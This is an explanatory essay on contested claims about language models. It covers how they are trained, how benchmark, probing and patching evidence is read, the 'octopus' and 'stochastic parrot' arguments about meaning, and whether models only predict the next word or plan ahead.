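# Claims about language models that were dismissed and later accepted, or accepted and later dismissed

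## What must a reader know about language models to follow these disputes?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2020, researchers and commentators have confidently claimed that the models could never learn what words mean, that they could not plan, or that they had already matched human experts at some task. Many of these claims were dismissed and later accepted, or accepted and later dismissed. To follow the disputes, a reader needs to know something about how developers build and run the models, and what an experiment on one of them can show.

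### How developers make a model

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software splits text into tokens before the model receives it, and may not split a word where a reader would. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on arguments against attributing mental states to language models, gives the example of "strawberry", which may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random. As CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains, an automatic procedure then adjusts them so that the function becomes more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand.

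The first stage of adjustment is pretraining. Developers gather text from the web, books and computer code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. They divide it into pairs, each with an opening stretch of text and the token that follows it. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* gives the example "The cat sat on the mat", in which "The" is paired with "cat", "The cat" with "sat", and so on. For each pair, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next slightly more probable.

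Suppose the opening is "The cat sat on the" and the text continues with "mat". With invented figures, and counting each word as one token, the probabilities might change like this:

| Next token | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| floor | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| sofa | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| moon | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| all others | 0.92 | 0.199 |

Each column sums to 1, so "mat" can gain only if other tokens lose. The number that pretraining lowers is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: −ln 0.02 = 3.91 early on, and −ln 0.40 = 0.92 later. Over a text of N tokens, developers take the average:

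loss = −(1/N) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token in position i, and P is the probability the model gave it based on all the tokens before it. The loss never reaches zero on ordinary text, because the same opening continues with "floor" in one document and "sofa" in another. The best a model can do is match how often each continuation occurs. Perplexity, a related measure, is e raised to the power of the average loss. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls it the standard measure for pretraining. In the example, perplexity falls from 50 to 2.5, so the later model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two or three equally likely words. CSET notes that prediction of internet text improves smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, while scores on individual tasks change more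 erratically.

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. In an example from the RLHF Book, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Developers train the model further to turn it into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they repeat the prediction exercise on a much smaller set of carefully chosen text, according to CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*.

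In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, a person or program scores it, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model that approximates human preferences, which developers use to shape tone and teach a model when to refuse. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a checker that tests whether the answer is correct or the code runs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a common version in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, the checker gives each +1 or −1, and the adjustment depends on how each answer did relative to the others. The procedure rewards a token for its part in a successful answer, whether or not any human text contains it, and researchers disagree on whether "next-word predictor" still describes a model trained this way.

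### How people use one

A model's parameters stay fixed during ordinary use. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next, and models score higher on a test that allows ten attempts than on a test that allows one.

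Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, are trained by reinforcement learning to write long intermediate work before they answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal on how extra writing affects what a transformer, the standard design for language models, can compute. A transformer that must answer in a single pass cannot solve many problems whose steps depend on one another. Each further token it writes gives it another pass and, in theory, widens the range of problems it can solve. The paper also cites an experiment in which allowing more of these tokens raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions.

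Many current products also surround the model with software that lets it run programs, search the web, keep notes and start other copies of itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability the model lacks on its own may appear in the system around it. So a critic and an enthusiast may both have reported correctly if the critic tested the model alone and the enthusiast tested the whole system.

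### Test scores, contamination and obfuscation

The same textbook illustrates the available evidence with a test from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. A researcher can ask the model where Maxi will look and score its answer. If the researcher also has access to the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes between reading and writing), they can check whether that activity carries information about where Maxi *believes* the chocolate is. They can also alter the activity so that it encodes a different belief, then see whether the answer changes from blue to green.

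A score on a set of test problems shows how well a model answered those problems under the conditions of the test. The score alone doesn't establish whether the model has a general ability, because a model can score well without the ability or badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf compare these cases to a student who cheats and a student who knows the material but panics. They complain that people who study language models look for the first kind of case but rarely for the second.

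Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, is the counterpart of cheating. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. Developers may collect the test files along with the rest of the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems. Fine-tuning data may include similar questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank. Deleting exact copies is not enough, because a paraphrase keeps the structure of the original. New tests help only for a while. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people copy them into code repositories and forums so quickly that developers struggle to keep them out of the next training run.

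Failures need the same scrutiny. Models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" received the word as three tokens rather than as individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* likens this to a limit of perception. Millière and Rathkopf discuss another case, in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions and training, and when Lampinen put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

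Researchers test whether a model depends on familiar wording through obfuscation, which means replacing the meaningful names in a problem with random strings so that only its formal structure remains. If the model scores as well as before, it did not need the names, but a lower score doesn't show why the new names did harm. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) disguised the rules of 35 games with numbered placeholders, dictionary words or random strings, and found only a mild drop in performance when models had to work out game states over several steps. It suggests that placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" cause a separate problem because they look so alike. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), which uses "obfuscation" more broadly for any rewriting that preserves a problem's logic, attributes the failures it reports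 to heavy reliance on memorisation.

Both readings appeared in an exchange over analogies between strings of letters. Webb and colleagues had reported that models matched or beat average human scores on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which is a separate weakness of those models.

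### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. A researcher runs the model over many sentences, records its activity at one stage of the computation, and labels each recording with the fact, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. High accuracy, with proper controls, shows that the activity contains the information in a form the probe can extract. If accuracy is low, a more powerful probe might still extract it.

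The controls matter because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang therefore trained probes a second time on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 50% on the random ones reveals something about the model, but if it scores 85% on the random ones, its accuracy on the real labels probably comes mostly from its own ability to memorise.

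A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activity and found that losing an easily readable property did not always make its word predictions much worse. Giulianelli and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activity. The model improved on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

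Experiments like these are interventions, deliberate changes to a model's internal activity, made to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a widely used procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activity. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activity at one chosen place with the saved values, and looks at how the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" have moved. Van Duijn and colleagues express the effect as a fraction of the full difference between the prompts:

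effect = (P_patched − P_Colosseum) / (P_Louvre − P_Colosseum)

where P is the probability of "Paris" in each run. If the Louvre prompt gives "Paris" 0.90, the Colosseum prompt gives it 0.02 and the patched run gives it 0.68, the effect is 0.66/0.88, or 0.75.

A shift towards "Paris" shows that the activity there contributes causally to the answer, for prompts like these. An unchanged answer shows that this replacement alone was not enough to alter it. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, concludes from an unchanged answer that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda give reasons for more caution. If an answer needs two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect. If a researcher disables a component, a backup may take over. In one study, the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

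Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even a positive result, which shows a causal contribution under one set-up, does not fully explain a model's algorithm. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applied patching to models reading computer code, repeats this warning. Interventions also require access to a model's parameters, so most published ones concern small models and narrow tasks, as van Duijn and colleagues note.

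### How much a claim asserts

Suppose a researcher tests a language model called Alder on 100 puzzles about train timetables, and it solves four. The claim "Alder fails at timetable puzzles" describes that result. Other people can check the claim by repeating the test, and it stays true of Alder even if next year's model solves 95.

The claim "Language models fail at timetable puzzles" covers many models that the researcher never tried. Supporting it requires a fair sample of models and prompts, with enough room for the models to write out their work. The claim is also implicitly about the models available when it was made, so it goes out of date once a new model solves 95 of the puzzles, even if it was sound before.

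"No language model could solve timetable puzzles" is an in-principle claim. One genuine success would refute it, but no number of failures can establish it, so its defenders need an argument from the nature of language models, ideally a proof. Noam Chomsky and other linguists, for example, held that language models learn impossible human languages as readily as possible ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) says one might expect claims that strong to be backed by extensive formal analysis or experimental evidence. Even a proof covers only the set-up it describes. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on answering in one pass, for instance, does not apply to a model that writes out its steps. People can also disagree about what counts as a language model. If Alder's successor solves the puzzles by writing a program and running it, one side will call that a success and the other may call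 it a different kind of system.

Praise stretches in the same way, from "Alder solved 95 puzzles" to "language models can solve any timetable puzzle".

A sentence like "language models fail at timetable puzzles" contains no "some", "most" or "all", so a modest claim can easily become a sweeping one. Linguists call such sentences generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees how widely research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Psychologists rated generic conclusions about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them as broader than laypeople did. The conclusions came from psychology and medicine, so the study applies to claims about AI only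 by analogy, but a specialist who writes "models fail" may well mean something narrower than the public understands.

### What it means to dismiss or accept a claim

A community has dismissed a claim when its members treat it as refuted or not worth answering, and has accepted it when they rely on it without feeling they need to argue for it. A community can do either whether or not the claim is true. Surveys of researchers capture only some of this, because other communities are also involved, and one may accept a claim that another dismisses. CSET describes an example. A 2022 paper, mainly by researchers at Google, described abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and a 2023 paper from Stanford argued that the suddenness came from the choice of measure. The science committee of the US House of Representatives then wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the 2022 paper,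 while researchers continued to debate the question.

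## Can a model trained only on text learn what words mean?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They were objecting to colleagues and journalists who said that the language models of the time, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, understood language. Their claim covers every system trained only to predict text, whatever its design and however much text it receives.

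### Form, meaning and the octopus

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. People produce forms for a purpose, which the paper calls communicative intent, and the purpose concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a change to an actual window. Meaning is then a relation between expressions and intents:

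M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of intents. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever speakers can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding e means working out i. Listeners do this partly from conventional meaning, which is what stays constant across all uses of an expression, and partly from what they know about the speaker and the situation. For example, a listener who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a China trip is a person who has recently been to China.

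A language model's training data contain expressions but not intents. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner cannot recover the relation between the two from these data alone. More text would not help, because it would only add expressions.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

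O manages small talk well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but he notices that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O would fail here, because the task requires him to connect words with things, as well as to reason and be inventive.

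Bender and Koller describe two further thought experiments that leave out the reasoning. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and must then say what a program prints. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous and say that this is their point, because the training data lack what the tests require.

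They also cite research on children. Kuhl found that infants learning English could pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who played with them but not from television. Baldwin found that toddlers learned a new label from someone paying attention to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings count against the idea that children learn language just by listening. They are weaker evidence about machines, which are designed differently, have far more text to learn from, and so might not need the same help.

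### The tests on GPT-2

In an appendix, Bender and Koller put GPT-2 in the octopus's place. They gave it a passage in which a man called Robinson, chased by a bear and holding some sticks, asks a survivalist for advice. They printed the first five continuations it produced. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, Robinson was to place the sticks over his head, and his heart would then stop. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "Just hug it and die." Bender and Koller inferred that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks but not what the sentences meant.

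A second appendix gives five continuations by GPT-2 of "Three plus five equals". Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story without giving a number. The problem, they wrote, is "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", where LM means language model. Despite the word "current", the claim seems to cover more than the models of 2019, because they had introduced the test as an example of a task that requires interpreting language "into an external world", here arithmetic, and they argued that no system trained only to predict text could do that.

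OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before the conference at which Bender and Koller presented the paper. The model was 116 times larger than the largest GPT-2 and, like GPT-2, had trained only on text. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 solved all of 2,000 random two-digit additions and about 80% of 2,000 three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of them, so memorised sums explain very little of the three-digit result.

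Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), a critique written shortly after the conference, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3. The model got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

GPT-3 was still unreliable. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) report that they gave it 157 common-sense tests in August 2020 and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. Some critics attributed such failures to the model not knowing what words mean. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes Gary Smith, who asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It answered that there was nothing to worry about. Smith explained that such systems "literally do not know what any of the words in the question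 mean". He asked three more times, and GPT-3 answered first that it depended on whether he had a TV, then that it was not safe, and then that it was safe.

One of the four replies was correct, which is hard to explain if the model knew none of the words, although it could have been a lucky guess. Gwern argues more generally in *GPT-3* that samples can show that a model knows something but can't show that it doesn't, because a different prompt might have drawn the knowledge out.

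Michael also objects to the GPT-2 tests because GPT-2 learned to continue web text, and a web page containing "Three plus five equals" may well be a story in which a character gets the sum wrong. He compares this with an experiment by Allyson Ettinger, in which BERT's top guesses for the gap in "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". That result might show that BERT cannot represent negation, or only that predicting a likely word differs from stating a truth. By this reasoning, the wrong sums were never good evidence that GPT-2 lacked meaning. Michael adds that readers unconvinced by GPT-3's successes should be equally sceptical of GPT-2's failures.

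### Two theses in one argument

Bender and Koller combined two theses. One is that if meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, then text alone does not contain it, and a system trained only on text has never been shown what its words are about. This thesis depends on the definition of meaning and implies nothing about how the system will behave. Even if O gave A flawless advice about the bear, a defender of the thesis could say that only A had connected the words with sticks and bears.

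The philosopher John Searle had defended a similar position in 1980 with his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. Searle accepted that the answers might be indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's, but he argued that nothing in the room understood them.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the behaviour of a system trained only on form would reveal that it didn't understand language. They wrote that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that O's use of language would eventually diverge from that of a speaker who knows the world. Michael points out that the general prediction is weak, because it requires only that there be some test the system will fail. Passing any particular test doesn't refute it. Evidence could refute only their predictions about specific examples, and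 a text-only model solved the simplest of these within months.

A passage on machine translation shows the difference between the theses. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. This reply is consistent, but it allows success at any task to count as evidence that the task did not need meaning, which leaves only the definitional thesis.

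### The case for the definitional thesis, and the replies

Michael defends the definitional thesis better than the appendices do. He reads the octopus as an illustration of what the training data leave out, and quotes Bender making the same point in the conference chat. B knows what a stick is, can imagine what A needs, and can adapt to a situation new to them both. GPT-3 had probably absorbed its advice from pages about wildlife, so the advice would not show that it could do these things, and Gwern had to shape the prompt to get that advice.

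Michael's other example is factual knowledge. A model trained on text will store many true statements, along with common beliefs, what American schools teach and what the news has reported. These overlap heavily but sometimes disagree, and there is no reason to expect the model to treat the true statements differently. A user who wants facts has to specify that through prompting or further training. On this view, the model's words are linked to the world largely through how people use the model.

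Still, it does not follow from the absence of meaning in the data that a learner cannot infer it. Statisticians routinely infer things that their data do not contain. Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between unobserved states and gives off observable signals. From the signals alone, a learner can sometimes recover how many states there are and how they follow one another. It then needs only a small amount of extra information to match each recovered state with its real counterpart. (The example is generous, as Michael acknowledges, because the learner is told in advance what kind of system it is dealing with.)

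Michael applies the idea to colour words. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those terms refer to. If O then comes ashore and A shows him examples of light, warm and saturated colours and their opposites, he can pick out lavender without having been shown it. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender accepted some of this in the chat, writing that a "toe hold" combined with the structure of language could in principle take a learner "a long ways", though she declined to say that such systems existed.

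There was some evidence that GPT-3 had picked up structure of this kind. Gwern reports that Harley Turan got it to match emoji with plausible colour codes, the strings of characters that specify colours on a screen. The codes are text, so GPT-3 had still seen no colours, but anyone can check the matches by displaying the colours and looking at them.

Michael suspects that the toehold could be very small, and uses the Java example to show why. Programmers include tests in their code, many of them lines such as assertEquals(f(x), 12), which checks that the function f returns 12 for input x. To predict the token after "assertEquals(f(x),", a model has to estimate what f would return if the program were run. Bender and Koller had anticipated this point, arguing that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret these tests, and that the learner would then have "partial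 grounding", meaning some connection to things outside the text. Michael answers that the lines are easy to recognise from their syntax, so a good enough predictor might learn to use them without help.

This exchange matters more for real models than the octopus thought experiment does. If unit tests count as grounding, then presumably so do the worked sums, recipes and colour codes that are common on the web, which means web text is not pure form and the thesis does not apply to GPT-2 or GPT-3. If all of these count as form, then form carries a good deal of information about what expressions stand for, and the argument that text offers too little to learn from is much weaker.

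A more radical reply, Borchmann's *Language Models Model Language* (2025), rejects the definition. It follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that most words can be defined through other words and only a few must be taken as given, like axioms in mathematics. Borchmann argues that to use "justice" correctly, a model needs only to learn how the word relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. GPT-3 could do something like this with words it had never seen. When a prompt defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles".

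The reply works better for "justice" than for "coconut". The few words that Mańczak took as given serve much the same purpose as Bender's toehold, and Borchmann does not explain how a model would acquire them. He considers it irrelevant whether mastering these relations amounts to human-like understanding, but Bender and Koller were asking about that kind of understanding, so on that point he does not answer them.

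### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the argument its slogan, but the paper is mostly about whether language models can be too big. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. It also argues that text collected from the internet overrepresents dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, and recommends that developers build datasets only as large as they can document.

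According to the paper, language models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", a claim it takes from Bender and Koller. The paper does not list those tasks when it makes the claim, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase which future achievement would count against it. The practical worry is that people read meaning into fluent text and so may take a model's output more seriously than they should. The main recommendations do not depend on the claim, because developers could measure emissions and document their data whether or not the models understood anything.

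"Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a model as "stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed in its vast training data" (quoted in Underwood 2021, *Latent spaces of culture*). If this means that models reassemble fragments they have seen, it fits badly with GPT-3's answers to sums that were almost all missing from its training text. The description can also be read broadly enough to cover any output whose probabilities a model learned from text, but that includes correct answers to new problems, so it tells us little about what a model can do.

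Underwood, who studies literary history, was not troubled by the description. Historians already find meaning in nursery rhymes, genres and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose, and he thought they could read a model's output in the same way. This is a reason to interpret the output, but it doesn't show that the model understands it, and Bender and Koller had already said that A could make sense of O's messages.

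The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon became better known than the paper's recommendations. In December 2020, before the paper was published, Google and Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of its Ethical AI team, were in a dispute over it. The phrase has since become a general name for the view that language models mimic text statistically without understanding it. By 2025 it covered several different objections to language models. Borchmann used it that year to sum up what he considers the dominant verdict in linguistics, that the models are fundamentally flawed because they lack "deep structure or grounded meaning". Deep structure comes from Chomsky's theory of grammar and played no part in Bender and Koller's argument.

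### Models that no longer train on text alone

The leading models of 2026 also train on images and by reinforcement learning, so they fall outside the 2020 thesis. Bender and Koller allowed that a learner could acquire aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, from dialogues labeled by whether they succeeded, or from reading-comprehension data that specify how pieces of text relate. Their photograph test was impossible because the model never saw which words went with which pictures, and training on captioned images supplies that link. Reinforcement learning with a checker that runs code gives the model information about what code does when it runs, which the Java test withheld. User ratings provide some noisy information about whether an answer served the intent behind the question.

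The successes and failures of current chatbots therefore cannot settle the old argument, which is about text-only systems. The relevant evidence comes from models like GPT-3 and from base models trained only on text, and on arithmetic that evidence went against Bender and Koller.

The definitional thesis still has defenders. Bender (2024) prefers the term "corpus model" to "language model", and maintains that the distribution of words gives clues to similarity of meaning but "nothing like understanding". The argument is also used in teaching, and *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) offers lecturers counterarguments, on the grounds that many students know the octopus argument but have probably never examined it critically.

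It is still unclear how much the images and the scored answers add to what a model has already learned from text. Michael records that Jesse Dunietz asked a similar question in the 2020 conference chat, about how much grounding a learner could derive from a very small initial amount, a great deal of text and clever statistics.

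## Is a language model only predicting the next word?

Critics often dismiss language models by saying they "only predict the next word". The phrase can describe how developers train a model, how the model produces text, or what it computes before it writes each word. People often switch between these meanings, usually from a true statement about training to a doubtful one about the computation.

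### Training, output and computation

The phrase accurately describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the score of a whole answer determines which tokens become more probable, and no text supplies the right next token. After this training, a probability of 0.4 for "mat" is just how often the model will write "mat" at that point, not an estimate of how often people do. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* argues that a model trained this way chooses tokens that lead to good results overall, and credits this stage with much of the behaviour that people call intelligent.

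As a description of output, the phrase holds at every stage of training and in ordinary use. (Diffusion language models do not write their tokens in order, but they are less popular for chatbots.)

Writing one token at a time does not limit what a model can write. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain this with the chain rule of probability:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

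The left side is the probability of a complete text, and the right side is a product of next-token probabilities. The rule applies to any source of text, including a novelist who decided on the ending before typing the first page. Next-word probabilities could describe her typing perfectly, but we could not tell from them whether she had planned the ending.

Yann LeCun and others have objected that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, and nothing repairs the errors, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01 and n = 200, more than 86% of answers contain an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this describes a failure to carry out a plan. The model may still predict the right next token at almost every step, and a program that checks the work and backs up after a mistake could then recover the answer. Reasoning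 models can do some of this themselves by correcting earlier steps in their written work.

If "only predicting the next word" describes a model's computation, it means that the model works out each word without regard to any later word. Neither the training target nor the output format establishes this, and there is some reason to expect the opposite. People choose words with later words in mind. An English writer puts "an" before "accountant" because of the noun, so a model that anticipates the noun will predict the article better. What a model computes at one token also feeds into its predictions of all later tokens, and pretraining adjusts the parameters for all those predictions together. A computation that doesn't help predict the next word can therefore still lower the loss if it helps predict a word ten places later.

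### Alexander's argument from evolution

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that people confuse levels of optimisation when they infer what a model computes from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem is thinking about maths, not about sex or how a good grade might eventually lead to children. A monk who vows celibacy makes that decision with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

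Alexander adds a level between evolution and thought. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, a process much like next-token prediction trained the brain too, yet nobody concludes from this that people only predict sensations. For AI, the company that designs the model corresponds to evolution, and next-token prediction to predictive coding. Researchers have to look inside the brain or the model to find out what either process built.

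His example from inside a model is Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Claude has to track how many characters are already on the line. It represents this count along a helix in a six-dimensional space. A separate dimension for each possible count would take about 100 dimensions, and a single dimension would be too coarse. Claude then compares the count with the line's length by, in effect, rotating the helix. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, but the computation behind it is nothing like looking up which token tends to follow the last one.

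The evolutionary analogy shows that the inference is invalid, whether or not predictive coding is the right theory of the brain. It can't show what language models compute. Evolution also produced sponges, which don't do maths, so a simple target at the outer level is compatible with rich thought and with none. The line-break study does give evidence about the computation, but Claude uses the character count to predict the very next token, so the study doesn't show that Claude considers words further ahead.

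A reader of *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* left a comment that is probably the best sceptical reply. The reader wrote that people who call models next-token predictors know about reinforcement learning, but mean that next-token prediction is a very large part of how developers make the models and that many of the models' shortcomings seem to come from it. The reader's examples were that the models' skills depend heavily on the available data and that they are better at reproducing good solutions than at inventing them. This reply doesn't depend on the claim that models only predict. Alexander accepts something close to it, since he expects the task that trained a system to leave it with particular strengths and weaknesses. The remaining disagreement is about which weaknesses the training causes, which is an empirical question, and a failure to look ahead is an obvious candidate.

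### The rabbit at the line break

Look-ahead means that a model internally selects a later word before it writes the words leading to it. Researchers usually call this planning, though it involves much less than finding a series of actions that reaches a goal. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes rhyming couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

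A model could improvise the rhyme by writing a sensible line and then choosing a last word that fits the sense and rhymes with "grab it". The researchers expected to find the model doing this.

They trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation with 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as a particular word or a rhyme, and used it to trace which features had contributed to "rabbit". Important ones were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Features for the rhyming sound had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these contributed to the word Haiku wrote. The "rabbit" features also contributed to "like" in the middle of the line, through features that tend to be active before comparisons.

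The researchers then changed the activity in Haiku. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and injected a "green" feature found in another poem, they could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. This worked only when they made the change at the line-break token.

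In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" while Haiku completed a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One line written with "rabbit" injected ended in "hare", which suggests that the feature represented the animal as well as the word.

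The 70% measures how often Haiku used a word that the researchers had put at the line break, not how often Haiku puts one there by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their second network may have missed some of the features, or that Haiku may not always look ahead.

They also report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample. The second network imitates Haiku imperfectly, and even a good explanation captures only a small part of what the model does. They present the cases as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. One case of look-ahead is enough to refute the claim that language models never look ahead, but these cases don't establish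 how common it is. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not release Haiku's parameters.

### One word ahead: "a" or "an"

In 2026 several groups ran similar tests on models whose parameters anyone can download. One group was Hanna and Ameisen (2026), and Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, their paper, counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a later word (forward planning) and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning). This definition is stricter than before. Earlier researchers had often trained a probe to read a future word from a model's activity and treated success as evidence of planning. But a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model has nothing to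 plan.

Their example of a near miss is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the representation plays no part in the choice of "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital.

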